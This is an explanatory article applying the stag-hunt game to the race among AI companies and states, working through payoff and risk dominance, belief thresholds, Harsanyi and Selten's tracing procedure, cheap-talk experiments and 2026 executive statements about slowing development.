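# Risk dominance and payoff dominance in stag-hunt models of AI races

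## What is a stag hunt, and what makes an AI race one?

In game theory, a stag hunt (or assurance game) is a situation in which two parties both do best by cooperating, but a party that cooperates alone gets the worst result. Each party therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so two outcomes are stable, one where both cooperate and one where neither does. Writers have applied the game to climate agreements, group hunting by orcas and, more recently, competition between companies and states to build advanced artificial intelligence.

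The case for applying the stag hunt to AI starts from what the competitors have said. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other large AI companies would pause too. He answered "I think so," according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed at least to minimum standards. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, shared a stage with Hassabis at the same meeting. Amodei expected AI to match human abilities within a year or two, and wished it would take the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator told him that he could just slow down. According to the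 Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and that a deal in which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to make enforceable.

The race continued even as AI companies endorsed slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, and models kept growing more powerful,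 according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

Several competitors say they would all be better off going slower, but none has slowed by much. The stag hunt offers an explanation other than insincerity, in which each competitor means what it says and still has good reason to carry on.

### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A party of hunters can catch a stag only if every man keeps to his post. If one of them goes after a hare that runs within reach, he eats, but his companions lose the stag. David Hume gave two similar examples. In one, two men sit in a boat that moves only if both row. In the other, two neighbours have a meadow to drain, where one man's work is wasted unless the other does his part.

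The modern version has only two hunters, who each choose what to hunt without knowing the other's choice. They can catch the stag only if they work together. Either can catch a hare alone, but it is worth far less. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

A *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a hunter, a company or a government. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one player. It counts everything the player cares about, so a company's payoff can include its fear of a catastrophe as well as its profits. A player's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other players do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others. No player can gain by changing its action alone, but the result may still be bad for all of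 them.

### The game in numbers

For AI, call the two actions *restraint*, which means holding development to an agreed safe pace, and *racing*, which means developing as fast as possible. With two players and two actions, one player can meet with four results:

- R, if both restrain
- T, if it races while the other restrains
- P, if both race
- S, if it restrains while the other races

The game is a stag hunt when R exceeds both T and P, and P exceeds S. The table below uses R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0 as an example, for two players, A and B, in identical positions. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

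| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

In the top left cell, both players restrain and each gets 10. If either player alone switched to racing, it would get 8, so neither has a reason to switch and joint restraint is an equilibrium. The 2 points a player would lose by switching (R minus T) are its *gain from matching restraint*.

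In the bottom right cell, both players race and each gets 4. A player that stopped racing alone would get 0, so joint racing is also an equilibrium. The 4 points that player would lose (P minus S) are the *lone-restraint loss*. Both players know they would each get 10 in the top left cell, but neither can get there unless both stop racing at once.

The other two cells do not last. Where A restrains and B races, A has 0 and would get 4 by racing, while B has 8 and would get 10 by restraining. Both want to change. If A moves first they end up in joint racing, and if B moves first they end up in joint restraint. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player leaves its choice to chance, with exactly the odds that make the other indifferent. It is fragile: if one side leans a little towards either action, the other does best to follow.)

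The AI version differs from the simplest stag hunt in that a company gains more from racing when its rival holds back, so T is 8 here and P is 4. In the hunt, a hare is worth the same whether or not the other hunter waits for the stag, so T equals P.

### One number away from the prisoner's dilemma

Most writing on cooperation starts from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, though some authors, among them the philosopher Brian Skyrms, think the stag hunt at least as instructive. To turn the table above into a prisoner's dilemma it is enough to raise T from 8 to 12:

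| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **A races** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Racing is now better whatever the other player does. Its payoff is 12 rather than 10 if the rival shows restraint, and 4 rather than 0 if the rival races. Joint racing is the only equilibrium left, although both players still prefer joint restraint.

The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, it is enough for A to be certain that B will restrain, because A's best response is then to restrain too. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even with that certainty, because racing against a restrained rival gives the highest payoff, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 3 on any player that races against a restrained rival would lower T from 12 to 9, below R, and make the game a stag hunt again.

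Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down but none will do so unilaterally. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) took the same remarks to suggest that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same, which is a stag hunt. Preferring that everyone slow down implies that R exceeds P, and refusing to slow down alone implies that P exceeds S. Both orderings hold in both games. The games differ in whether R exceeds T, meaning whether a company would stop if its rivals stopped, even though it could then take the lead unopposed. Chang's question to Hassabis came close to this, but she asked whether he would advocate a pause that everyone was willing to join,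 and a person can sincerely advocate such a pause in either game.

There are also reasons to be cautious about such statements. Nonzero pointed out that Hassabis's answer was easy to give, since nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. Ya Libnan reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's later proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. If Sacks is right, support for a slowdown may have more to do with keeping competitors out than with safety.

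### What the payoffs stand for

For a company, racing means training and releasing each model as soon as it can. Events in 2026 suggest what restraint might involve. In July, Hassabis suggested that companies share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if major risks turn up, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. In November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider, among other measures, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. It did not wait for rivals to do the same, but the restraint was partial, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller-scale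 research inside the company continued.

For a state, restraint would mean holding its companies to such limits while a rival state does the same. Racing would mean leaving its companies unrestricted or helping them go faster. The four payoffs might then include the following.

| Payoff | For a company | For a state |
|---|---|---|
| R: both restrain | Market position much as before, and time to find and fix dangers | Balance of power much as before, and less risk of a disaster from either side |
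| T: races alone | A commercial lead, along with the danger from its own hurried development | A military and economic lead, along with the same danger |
| P: both race | No secure lead, and the full danger | No secure lead, and the full danger |
| S: restrains alone | Lost customers and investors, while the rival's systems remain dangerous | A rival with the upper hand, while its systems remain dangerous |

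The rewards in the T row and the losses in the S row are both large. In September, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's November listing raised $81.3 billion. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

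Because there is so much to win by racing alone, an AI race is a stag hunt only if something lowers T below R. The usual candidate is a danger that the racer also faces. Fudenberg and Koh built a model of two companies in which further development risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits, and only the more advanced company's technology determines that risk. A company that stops while its rival continues therefore loses profit and gains no safety, which puts S below P. Once the rival has stopped, the remaining company alone decides whether the risk continues, and it has to weigh the growth in its profits against the chance of losing everything. If another year of development would raise all its future profits by 5 per cent, continuing would be worth a 2 per cent chance of disaster but not an 8 per cent chance.

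When the risk is high relative to the profits from further development, each company in the model prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. When the risk is low, each keeps developing regardless of what the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states such as the US and China.

Researchers dispute whether real AI races have the payoffs of a stag hunt, and much of the dispute is about how large the danger is. Players act on their own estimates of the danger, which may differ. Even if only B believes the danger is small enough that T exceeds R, B will race whatever A does, and A's best response is then to race as well. Whether a race is a stag hunt may also depend on whether the players are companies or states. At Davos, Amodei argued that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between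 himself and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". He was much less hopeful about an agreement between governments.

Even if the payoffs are those of a stag hunt and both players know it, the game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and the concept of equilibrium does not determine which one they will reach. Both players do better under joint restraint, where they get 10 each, than under joint racing, where they get 4 each. But a player that restrains while its rival races gets 0, whereas a player that races gets at least 4 whatever its rival does. In this example, joint racing is the equilibrium favored by the criterion that game theorists call risk dominance.

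## How are payoff dominance and risk dominance defined and calculated?

Harsanyi and Selten (1988) proposed both criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* as parts of a theory that would select one equilibrium in every game. They held that the solution should depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the setting in which people play it (van Damme 2002, *Strategic equilibrium*). Rivals' past actions and messages to each other therefore matter only if they change the game, for instance by altering a payoff.

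An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. For two players in identical positions, this only requires comparing R with P. Since R exceeds P in every stag hunt, joint restraint is always payoff dominant. T and S are irrelevant because they are payoffs from outcomes that are not equilibria. If S in the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0) fell to minus one million, joint restraint would still be payoff dominant, although few people would then choose restraint unless they were very sure the other side would too.

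### The belief threshold

Risk dominance takes that danger into account. Suppose A thinks that B will restrain with probability q, and so will race with probability 1 − q. A's expected payoff from each action is the average of its two possible payoffs, weighted by how likely A thinks they are:

- Restraint: qR + (1 − q)S
- Racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Subtracting one line from the other shows that restraint is better when

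q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

On the left is the gain from matching restraint, multiplied by the chance that B restrains. On the right is the lone-restraint loss, multiplied by the chance that B races. The two sides are equal when q has the value

q* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

This is the *belief threshold*. A does better to restrain above it and to race below it. In the running example, R − T is 2 and P − S is 4, so q* is 4/6, or two thirds. At that belief, both actions have an expected payoff of 6.67. A player who thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain should race, even though it expects restraint and prefers joint restraint to any other outcome.

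In a game between two identical players, the *risk-dominant* equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to take either action. In the running example, when q is one half, restraint has an expected payoff of 5 and racing has 6, so joint racing is risk dominant. Restraint is the better action at even odds if q* is below one half, which, by the formula for q*, is true exactly when R − T exceeds P − S. Joint restraint is therefore risk dominant if a player gains more by matching a rival's restraint than it loses by restraining alone. If the two amounts are equal, neither equilibrium is risk dominant.

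The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two amounts. In Van Damme's stag hunt, R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, so the gain from matching restraint is 1 and the lone-restraint loss is 2. The threshold is again two thirds, although every payoff except S differs from the running example.

The threshold also divides the possible beliefs into two *basins of attraction*. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes players who meet repeatedly, choose the best action given their beliefs, and then adjust those beliefs towards what the other player just did. If both start with beliefs above q*, both restrain, and each becomes more confident that the other will restrain. If both start below q*, they race and that confidence falls. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on how quickly each learns.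 The basin of restraint runs from q* to 1, so its size is 1 − q*, which is one third in the running example. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) expresses the same quantity as the highest probability of the other player defecting at which cooperating is still worthwhile.

The table below keeps R at 10, T at 8 and P at 4, and lowers only S.

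| S | Lone-restraint loss (P − S) | Belief threshold (q*) | Risk-dominant equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% | Joint restraint |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | Neither |
| 0 | 4 | 67% | Joint racing |
| −4 | 8 | 80% | Joint racing |
| −14 | 18 | 90% | Joint racing |
| −34 | 38 | 95% | Joint racing |

Joint restraint is payoff dominant in every row, by the same margin. The threshold rises quickly at first and then more slowly, and it never reaches 100 per cent, so a player who is certain of its rival's restraint should always restrain. Dal Bó and colleagues illustrate this with two games that differ only in S, which is −1 in the first and −100 in the second. The formula gives a threshold of one third for the first game and 98 per cent for the second, where even a slight doubt about the other player makes cooperation a mistake.

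### When the rivals are unequal

Two rivals may have different payoffs. For example, a company with other large businesses may lose less by restraining alone than a company that sells only AI. Each player then has its own threshold, so if each thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or race, one may restrain while the other races.

For such games, Harsanyi and Selten compare two Nash products, one for each equilibrium. The product for joint restraint multiplies together what each player would lose if that player alone abandoned it (R − T). The product for joint racing multiplies the corresponding losses from abandoning racing (P − S). The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. The products are named after John Nash, who used the product of two players' gains to choose between outcomes in bargaining.

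Suppose the players have these payoff differences:

| | R − T | P − S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| **B** | 6 | 2 | 1/4 |
| **Product** | 12 | 8 | |

Joint restraint is risk dominant because its product is 12, compared with 8 for joint racing. Even so, A needs to believe that B is more than two thirds likely to show restraint before doing so itself. If both players had A's payoffs, the products would be 4 for joint restraint and 16 for joint racing, so joint racing would be risk dominant.

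An equivalent test, which van Damme also gives, is that joint restraint is risk dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 11/12. To see that the tests agree, write g for a player's gain from matching restraint and l for its lone-restraint loss. The thresholds add up to less than 1 when A's threshold is below 1 minus B's:

l_A / (g_A + l_A) < g_B / (g_B + l_B).

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term gives l_A × l_B < g_A × g_B, the comparison of the two products.

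The sum of the thresholds also shows why A can sensibly restrain. B will restrain unless it thinks the probability that A will race is above three quarters. If A has no idea what B believes and treats every possible belief as equally likely, A should expect B to restrain with probability three quarters, which is above A's threshold of two thirds. By the same reasoning, B should expect A to restrain with probability one third, which is above B's threshold of one quarter, so both restrain.

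### The tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten built their general definition of risk dominance on this kind of reasoning. Each player first forms a provisional forecast of the other, treating all the beliefs the other might hold as equally likely. The players then follow the *tracing procedure*, gradually replacing these forecasts with each other's actual plans. At the start, each player plans the best response to its forecast alone. A weight t then rises from 0 to 1, and each player evaluates its actions by giving weight t to the other's current plan and weight 1 − t to the forecast. A player whose plan is no longer the best response switches to the other action. When t reaches 1, the forecasts no longer count and the plans form an equilibrium. If this is one of the two equilibria the players were comparing, it is the risk-dominant one.

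In the running example, each player expects the other to restrain with probability one third. This is below the threshold of two thirds, so both plan to race from the start and neither has a reason to switch. When the first plans conflict, the procedure determines which player switches. Suppose A thinks B is 90 per cent likely to restrain, and B thinks A is 50 per cent likely to restrain. A would plan to restrain and B to race. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's plan, so A becomes less confident that B will restrain and B becomes more confident that A will. A's confidence falls to two thirds when t is about 0.26, but B's would not have risen to two thirds until t was about 0.33. A therefore switches first, and both end up racing. For forecasts that would make both players switch at the same moment, Harsanyi and Selten devised a second version of the procedure, with a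 small penalty for ruling out any action entirely.

With more than two players, the number of players can affect which equilibrium is risk dominant. Suppose restraint yields a payoff of 10 if every company restrains and 0 otherwise, while racing always yields 4. With two companies, the gain from matching restraint is 6 and the lone-restraint loss is 4, so q* is 40 per cent and joint restraint is risk dominant. If a third company with the same payoffs joins, the provisional forecast is still that each company will restrain with probability 60 per cent, but the chance that both of a company's rivals restrain is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. This is below the 40 per cent needed to favour restraint, so joint racing becomes risk dominant.

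Theories differ on where the line falls in these larger games. Carlsson and van Damme's *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (1991) compares Harsanyi and Selten's solution with several alternatives, including one in which players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs. If racing paid 3.5 in the three-company game, Harsanyi and Selten's method would select joint restraint, because the chance that both other companies restrain would be 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 per cent, and a company would need only 35 per cent. Under slight uncertainty about payoffs, according to van Damme, three companies should restrain only if racing pays less than a third of what joint restraint pays, so at 3.5 they should race.

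### Payments that depend only on the rival's action

Suppose that a player receives an extra sum c whenever its rival restrains and an extra sum d whenever its rival races, whatever the player does itself. Its payoffs become:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player restrains** | R + c | S + d |
| **Player races** | T + c | P + d |

The gain from matching restraint is now (R + c) − (T + c), which is still R − T. The loss from restraining alone is (P + d) − (S + d), which is still P − S. The threshold and the Nash products depend only on these two differences, so the extra sums cannot change which equilibrium is risk dominant, even if A and B receive different sums.

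They can, however, change which equilibrium is payoff dominant. In the running example, let c be 0 and d be 7, so that each player receives 7 whenever its rival races. R and T remain 10 and 8, but P rises from 4 to 11 and S from 0 to 7. Joint racing now gives each player more than joint restraint (11 rather than 10), so it is payoff dominant and the game is no longer a stag hunt. But q* is still two thirds, so a player with a given belief about its rival should act as it would have without the payments. A payment can change that choice only if it depends on the player's own action.

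Harsanyi and Selten made this property one of the four axioms from which they derived risk dominance in games with two players and two actions. As van Damme states them, the axioms are:

- *Completeness*: either one equilibrium risk dominates the other or the two are tied.
- *Symmetry*: if the players are in mirror-image positions and prefer opposite equilibria, the two equilibria are tied.
- *Best-reply invariance*: two games in which every belief calls for the same action have the same risk-dominant equilibrium.
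- *Payoff monotonicity*: if an equilibrium is tied or already risk dominant, raising one player's payoff from it, with all other payoffs the same, makes it risk dominant.

The result about extra sums is a case of best-reply invariance. The reason for this axiom is that risk dominance, as Van Damme describes it, rests on "strictly individualistic rationality considerations". A player deciding alone can choose only its own action, so it compares what restraint and racing would each bring, given what it expects its rival to do. A sum it receives whichever action it chooses gives it no reason to prefer either action. The amount by which R exceeds P gives it no reason either, because no player can move the game from joint racing to joint restraint by itself.

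The Nash-product test follows from the axioms. Take a game in which A gets 2 from joint restraint and 1 from joint racing, B gets 1 and 2, and both get 0 if their actions differ. The players are in mirror-image positions, so the equilibria are tied. A's threshold is one third and B's is two thirds, so they add up to 1. Any game whose thresholds add up to 1 has the same best replies as some mirror-image game of this kind, so by best-reply invariance its equilibria are also tied. If one player's payoff from joint restraint then rises, that player's threshold falls, the sum drops below 1 and, by monotonicity, joint restraint becomes risk dominant.

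Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when it conflicted with risk dominance, so their theory selected joint restraint in the stag hunt. They did not apply best-reply invariance to the theory as a whole. Under their priority rule, the payments of 7 would switch the solution of the running example from joint restraint to joint racing, even though they do not change the best action at any belief. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* recounts that Harsanyi abandoned the payoff-dominance principle in 1995.

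### Risk aversion and worst cases

The "risk" in risk dominance is strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what the other player will do. This differs from risk aversion, which is a preference for safe results over gambles with the same average, such as $50 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Payoffs already reflect any risk aversion because they include everything a player cares about. In the running example, racing is risk dominant even for players who care only about their average payoff.

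If the payoffs are sums of money, the calculation has to account for risk aversion separately. Dal Bó and colleagues note that risk aversion shrinks the basin of restraint. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are billions of dollars and each player values money by its square root, so every extra billion matters less than the one before. R, T, P and S are then worth about 3.16, 2.83, 2 and 0. The gain from matching the other player's restraint shrinks to 0.33, while the loss from being the only one to show restraint is 2, and the threshold rises from 67 to 86 per cent.

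Experimenters can try to remove this effect by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize, so that each extra point raises the probability of winning by the same amount. Dal Bó and colleagues found that paying this way did not change how people played stag hunts, which suggests that risk aversion is not the main reason people fail to cooperate in them.

There is a similar doubt about whether adding the same amount to every payoff matters when the payoffs are sums of money. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2010) point out in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt* that it should make no difference if payoffs measure how good results are for the player. With money, the effect has to be tested in experiments, since people may treat a loss differently from a smaller gain.

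Risk dominance also differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. In the running example both select racing, which never yields less than 4. They give different results in an experiment that Paul Straub ran in 1995 and Dal Bó and colleagues later reanalysed. On the scale of the running example, its payoffs were R = 10, T = 4, P = 4 and S = 1. Racing always yields 4 and restraint may yield only 1, so maximin again selects racing. But the gain from matching restraint is 6 and the lone-restraint loss is 3, so q* is one third. Against an opponent equally likely to race or show restraint, restraint has an expected payoff of 5.5 and racing has 4, so joint restraint is risk dominant.

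In an AI race where T is at least as large as P, racing never pays less than P, whereas restraint may pay only S. A player following maximin would therefore race, however small the loss from restraining alone and however large the gain from matching the other player's restraint. Risk dominance depends on the sizes of that loss and gain, but some authors call the safer-looking equilibrium of a stag hunt "risk dominant" without checking the payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer introduce the equilibrium that way, but in the two-player game they simulated, joint hunting paid 2 and foraging always paid 1, so foraging was risk dominant only when a lone hunter's payoff was below 0.

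## Why might rivals who both prefer joint restraint still fail to choose it?

In the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0), both players prefer joint restraint to every other outcome, and each knows that the other does too. Game theorists disagree about whether this is enough to make restraint the rational choice.

### The case for payoff dominance

Under the payoff-dominance rule that Harsanyi and Selten adopted in 1988, rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. If both players follow this rule, and each knows that the other does, both restrain. But if both instead followed a rule of always racing, and each knew that the other did, racing would be just as rational. Harsanyi and Selten knew that they had assumed payoff dominance rather than derived it. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) quotes them as writing that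 players will not implement payoff dominance unless it is part of their idea of rationality "from the very beginning", and that free communication "in itself may not help".

Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives one reason to expect joint restraint. A focal point is an outcome that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. When Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked people in 1990 to name any year, many gave the year of their birth. When the experimenters paid them for matching a stranger's answer, most named 1990. Joint restraint stands out in a stag hunt because it is the best outcome for both players. In an AI race, however, joint racing may stand out too, since the companies are already racing.

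The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden defended the cooperative choice with a theory of *team reasoning*. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions is best for the group and does their part in it, whereas an individual reasoner chooses the best action given what the other player will probably do. Team reasoning does not require caring more about the other player, since the payoffs would already reflect any such concern.

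Bacharach allowed for the possibility that some players do not reason as a team. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability w and otherwise races, and the team's aim is the highest average payoff for the two players. If team reasoners restrain, the average is

10w² + 8w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 4 + 6w².

Suppose each player has probability w of being a team reasoner. If team reasoners restrain and other players race, the average expected payoff is above 4, the payoff from joint racing, for any w above zero. This is because a player that restrains alone loses 4 compared with joint racing, while its rival gains 4. A team reasoner should therefore restrain even if its rival is very unlikely to be one, whereas an individual reasoner would need w to be at least two thirds. If the payoff from restraining alone fell to −14, a team reasoner would need w to be above 70 per cent, and an individual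 reasoner would need at least 90 per cent.

Team reasoning explains how two players could reach joint restraint, but only if they see themselves as a team, which competing companies or states may not do. In Sugden's version, a member also needs reason to believe that the others will do their part, so joint restraint still depends on what each player expects of the others.

### Beliefs about beliefs

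The case against payoff dominance starts from those expectations. In the running example, a player should race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above 1 − q*, or one third. A can have that much doubt without thinking B greedy or reckless. Suppose A is sure that B would restrain if B trusted A, but sees a 40 per cent chance that B does not trust A and will therefore race. That chance is above one third, so A should race. B may be reasoning about A in the same way.

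Ariel Rubinstein's "electronic mail game" of 1989 is an extreme example of this. In a version for AI, development is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the running example. If it is fairly safe, T is 12 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both players race. Only A learns which is true. If there is danger, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

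If B receives nothing, development is probably fairly safe, so B races. If A knows of the danger but gets no confirmation, either A's message or B's reply was lost. The first is slightly more likely (50.25 per cent), because B could reply only if the message arrived. A therefore thinks B is more likely than not to race, and a one-third chance of that would be enough to make A race, so A races. If B received the message but got no answer to its confirmation, B faces the same problem and also races. The same argument applies at every later step. Even after a hundred messages, when both know of the danger and each knows that the other knows, both race.

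Joint racing wins here because it is risk dominant. If S were 3, a player would race only if it thought its rival at least 67 per cent likely to race, so a belief of 50.25 per cent would not carry racing from one step to the next. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) extends the reasoning to games with more actions. It calls an equilibrium *p-dominant* if each player's action in it is best whenever that player thinks the others are at least p likely to play their part. In the running example, the lowest such p is one third for joint racing and two thirds for joint restraint. The paper proves that an equilibrium is the only possible outcome if its lowest p is below the belief potential, a number that depends on what the players know about each other's information.

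Harsanyi replaced payoff dominance with a new theory. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995), he measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate the probability of each equilibrium, and took the most probable one as the solution. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Harsanyi wrote that Robert Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use "only risk dominance" to choose among equilibria.

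### Aumann's argument about talk

Aumann argued in 1990 that in some stag hunts, the players can't settle their doubts by talking, because they learn nothing about each other's intentions that way. His example had R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, but the argument also applies to the running example. If B intends to race, B will get 8 if A restrains and 4 if A races, so B gains by persuading A to restrain. If B intends to restrain, B also wants A to restrain, because B will then get 10 instead of 0. B therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it intends to do, so A learns nothing from the promise.

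How much A should learn from B's promise of restraint depends on how many of those who intend to race would also make it. Suppose A begins by thinking B equally likely to restrain or race, and that everyone who intends to restrain promises to. If half of those who intend to race make the same promise, hearing it raises A's belief that B will restrain from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, exactly the threshold. If all of them make it, A's belief stays at 50 per cent and A should race.

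The argument fails when T equals P. If T were 4 in the running example, B would get 4 from racing whatever A did, so it would gain nothing by misleading A. (Lowering T would also reduce the belief threshold to 40 per cent, making restraint more attractive even without talk.) If T were below P, a player that intended to race would want its rival to race too, so it would have a reason to announce its intention truthfully.

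The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling if B chooses its action before its message. But if B first promises restraint and expects A to believe it, B does best to keep the promise, for a payoff of 10 rather than 8. In a prisoner's dilemma, B would do better to break a promise that A believed.

### Experiments with messages

Russell Cooper and colleagues tested communication in 1992 in a game with payoffs of R = 1,000, T = P = 800 and S = 0, so the belief threshold was 80 per cent. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached joint restraint 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent when both could.

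Clark and colleagues compared this game with one in which T was above P (R = 1,000, T = 900, P = 700 and S = 0). They ran eight sessions at the University of Manchester with 160 participants, who each played ten rounds, with a different opponent each round. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer. The instructions made clear that this announcement was not binding.

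Without messages, people played the two games similarly, and joint restraint was rare in both. With messages, they announced restraint more than 80 per cent of the time in each game. When both players promised restraint, both kept the promise on 137 of 148 occasions in the first game, where T equalled P, but on only 32 of 130 in the second, where T was above P. In the second game, messages also raised the share of pairs in which only one player showed restraint from 27 to 47 per cent, because some players believed promises that their partners broke. The second game had a higher threshold (87.5 rather than 80 per cent), so T may not fully explain the difference, but most of those who broke a promise did so after their partner had also promised restraint.

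In a third game, a player who raced earned less if the other player chose restraint (T = 700) than if both raced (P = 900), so players had a reason to tell the truth about their plans. They announced restraint only 48.5 per cent of the time and mostly ended up in joint racing. Clark and colleagues suspect that players already earned so much from joint racing that the extra 100 points for joint restraint did not tempt them.

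Charness found that talk worked much better, even with T above P. His experiments in Barcelona had 252 participants. In the main treatment, one player in each pair wrote down an intended action before either chose. R, T and P were 90, 80 and 70, while S was 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session. Senders promised restraint 95 per cent of the time, and both players chose it in 86 per cent of all pairs. Lowering S from 50 to 0 made no clear difference, although it raised the threshold from 67 to 87.5 per cent.

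To test Farrell's reply, Charness had other senders choose their actions before writing their messages, in the game where S was 10. Joint restraint fell to 38 per cent. Two of the six groups restrained almost throughout, two soon settled on racing, and two remained mixed. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to see whether people simply felt bound by a written promise. Senders promised restraint 79 per cent of the time, but only about a tenth of those who promised it kept their word.

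| Experiment | T and P | Belief threshold | Who sent messages | Joint restraint without messages | Joint restraint with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Equal | 80% | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Equal | 80% | Both | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | Equal | 80% | Both | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | T higher | 87.5% | Both | 5.5% | 18.5% |
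| Charness, message first | T higher | 67–87.5% | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action first | T higher | 86% | One player | 13% | 38% |

When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with a message from one player, 84 per cent of pairs reached joint restraint, so the payoffs do not explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. He suggested that messages from both players may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of their partners.

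Whatever the cause, the best response to a promise differed between the two cities. In Barcelona, 89 per cent of senders who promised restraint under those payoffs kept the promise, just above the threshold of 87.5 per cent, so it was better to believe them. In Manchester, fewer than half of players restrained after both had promised to, so it was better not to believe a promise. Aumann was wrong that talk must be useless when T exceeds P, but players cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether talk will work.

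### The statements of September 2026

Aumann's argument applies to AI companies if a company that planned to race would gain from its rivals slowing down, for instance by winning their customers. It would then have a reason to call for a slowdown, just as a company that planned to hold back would. Rivals could therefore learn something about a company's plans from its statement only if making the statement would do more harm to a company that planned to race than to one that planned to hold back.

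Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. The second and third steps amount to an offer to slow down together, which a player in a stag hunt would make sincerely. But a company that meant to race could make the same offer just as easily if it expected no agreement to follow.

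The endorsements also included few commitments. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* quotes Elon Musk's reply as "Dario is right." Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to work out. Neither reply committed a company to anything. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's full plan.

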